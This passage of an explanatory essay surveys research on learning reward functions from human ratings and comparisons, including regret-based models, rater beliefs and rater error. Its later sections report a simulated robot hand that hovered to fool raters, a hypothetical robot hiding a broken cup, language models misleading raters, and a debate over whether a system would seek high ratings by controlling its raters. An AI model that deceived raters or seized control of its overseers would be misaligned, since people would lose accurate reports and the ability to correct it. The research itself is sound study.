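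Ratings of equal-length clips also can't show whether the robot should finish its task. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the robot reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step raises every clip's return by the same amount, so comparisons of returns stay the same, and so do ratings if the cut-points rise to match. But a robot that receives +1 per step will avoid the goal forever. Rating clips of different lengths on one scale would reveal the change, because adding 2 per step raises the returns of longer clips more. If each clip contains only one action, its return gives no information about how much less later rewards should count.

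### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Let V\*(*s*) be the expected return from situation *s* if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. Let Q\*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return if it first takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible. Then

regret = Σ [V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*)]

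where the sum runs over the clip's steps. In the opening example, the best available choice is worth 2 and the gamble is worth −2, so gambling has a regret of 4 whether the robot wins or loses. The safe option has a regret of 0. The car heading for the wall has a high regret before it crashes, because its best possible future has become much worse.

Unlimited comparisons between clips are provably enough to identify the best behaviour if the person compares them by regret. A clip has zero regret if every action in it was the best available, and positive regret otherwise. A person who prefers lower regret therefore ranks the zero-regret clips, and only those, at the top. Any reward function that predicts all of this person's choices must put the same clips at the top, so it implies the same best actions in every situation. The proof holds even if the person never errs.

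Error-free comparisons of returns can fail this test because they give only the order of the results, which isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. Ratings of returns have the same weakness if large and small wins both earn a 5. The proof for regret carries over to error-free ratings only if the rater reserves 5s for faultless clips. If she also gives a 5 to clips with small mistakes, her ratings can't distinguish them from faultless ones. With noisy ratings, her chance of giving a 5 could still distinguish them, provided it falls steadily as regret rises.

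Knox and colleagues also taught fifty people a delivery game in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for driving and for hitting sheep. The participants then made 1,812 comparisons between clips. Regret predicted their choices better than return did. The regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for the return model and 50% (0.69) for guessing. With small sets of comparisons, reward functions learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the return model. With large sets, both models always succeeded.

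These results show that people judging a clip consider where it leaves the van as well as what the van earned along the way. The game involved no chance, so the results don't show how people would judge a lucky gamble.

### Asking for the judgement the model assumes

A developer can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed people each clip's return or regret, trained them to judge by one or the other, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They changed it to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements of return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements of regret.

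| Method | Did answers move towards return? | Did answers move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | Slightly | No clear effect |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only 9 or 10 and may have been too small to detect an effect. Showing people the number also isn't practical, since a developer who knew it wouldn't need to ask them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training for regret didn't transfer to the new game because calculating regret tired people out. Even without training, people's answers in that game fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted return.

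They tried the rewording again in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit, but asking about decision-making had no significant effect. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", should have made people count good and bad luck, but it moved their answers towards regret instead.

Training people to answer as the model assumes doesn't guarantee a better reward function. When people trained to judge by return stayed in the same game, their answers fitted the return model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers did worse than the ones learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that is lost when people compare only returns.

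Both studies collected comparisons, so whether the same effects occur with ratings is untested. A developer could ask for two ratings of each run, one for the result and one for the decisions, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest doing with comparisons. Judgements of return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements of regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the gambling robot, the first rating would show how much the owner values a win, and the second would show whether the chance of winning was worth the risk. But in the survey about the operation, the operation's result changed people's answers even though they were asked only about the doctor's decision.

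### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Ratings of an action can also depend on what the robot usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. People scored each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for some people, acceptably for others and well for the rest. In the third round, it behaved acceptably for everyone. The first step of that round received an average score of +9.8 from people who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen acceptable behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

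MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such scores measure an action's *advantage*, which is its expected return minus that of the robot's usual behaviour. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one scores +1 when the robot usually takes the worst and −1 when it usually takes the best. This explains the switch from praise to criticism, but it predicts a score near zero when the behaviour hasn't changed, whereas people gave −18.3.

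*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts two training methods based on opposite answers to this question. TAMER treats a score as the action's value under a fixed ideal, while COACH, developed by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats it as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the robot currently tends to do. If people stop praising a robot once it has learned something, TAMER may cause the robot to unlearn it.

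A rating of an action also depends on what the rater expects to happen afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. The cliff road is the better choice only for a car that drives almost perfectly. If raters overestimate the car's skill, they will reward it for a choice that may kill its passengers. In a simulation, an agent that often moved at random scored −7.4 when the simulated rater knew how often it did so, and −8.5 when the rater assumed that it never did.

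Dandekar and colleagues also had people compare clips of fast and cautious driving after seeing the car drive well, seeing it crash, or seeing nothing. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen nothing. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

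Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's limits or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. But if people score an action against what they have just seen, as they did with the dog, showing them better behaviour may lower their ratings of everything else.

### Raters who misjudge what happened

Raters can be wrong about what happened in a run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating the feedback as a rating of what the rater believed had happened.

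Suppose the owner values a cleared table at 12 and a broken cup at −8, and every run takes the same time. In one run nothing breaks, in another she sees a cup break, and in a third the robot breaks a cup and hides the pieces.

| Run | What she believes | Value she rates | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing breaks | Nothing broke | 12 | 12 |
| A cup breaks in view | A cup broke | 4 | 4 |
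| A cup breaks and the robot hides it | Nothing broke | 12 | 4 |

A model that assumes the rater's ratings reflect what actually happened will infer that hiding the pieces of a broken cup is worth 8 points. If the designer knows what she believed, the third rating can instead be treated as evidence about a run without breakages. The second run shows that a broken cup is 8 points worse for her, so the robot should avoid hidden breakages too. But if the robot had hidden every broken cup, her ratings would not show how much she minds breakages.

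Lang and Forré work out in general when this ambiguity disappears. They describe each run by a list of features, such as breakages, and assume that the run's value is a weighted sum of these features. The ratings then determine the value of every possible run if the rater's beliefs about what she saw are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

Their main analysis assumes that people report a value for each observation, so it is closer to ratings than the work on regret is. But it assumes that the reports are exact and that the designer knows the rater's beliefs. They show that a less exact model of those beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to include the true one. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

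### Whether biased ratings teach a system to please the rater

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that people's ratings contain predictable errors and that a system which perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the raters. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth debate this in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be so dangerous. Wentworth replies that a small error everywhere would be fine, but that in some situations ratings are very far from what people want.

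Wentworth argues that a capable system will learn both what people want and how the rating process works. Whenever what people want conflicts with what gets high ratings in training, the system scores better by aiming for high ratings, so training favours that aim. Tyre objects that people would give terrible ratings to a system that seized control of its raters. Wentworth answers that a system that understood its training would avoid doing this in a simulation because the real raters would mark it down, but it would no longer have that reason once it could control the real raters.

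Tyre points out that a system may learn simple rules, such as not harming people, before it understands the rating process, and might then try to keep them. He also thinks a very large number of examples might determine what people value in every way that matters. By the end he finds Wentworth's argument plausible, but he doubts anyone can predict so confidently what very capable systems will be like.

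In the comments, one reader treats a rating as the true value plus an error. He reports a proof that selecting very strongly for high ratings can still produce great value if extreme errors are rare enough compared with extreme values. Another reader replies that the errors depend on the true value, and that ratings and value may become almost unrelated in situations unlike those in training.

Existing evidence supports a weaker version of Wentworth's claim. The robot hand earned rewards for looking successful, and Lang and Forré cite a study in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. Neither case shows that a system had made high ratings its goal. A system that wanted to help and one that wanted high ratings would behave the same wherever the raters judged correctly. Wentworth accepts that raters who knew everything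 would remove the pressure on a system to deceive them during training, but even their ratings couldn't show which of the two goals the system had learned.
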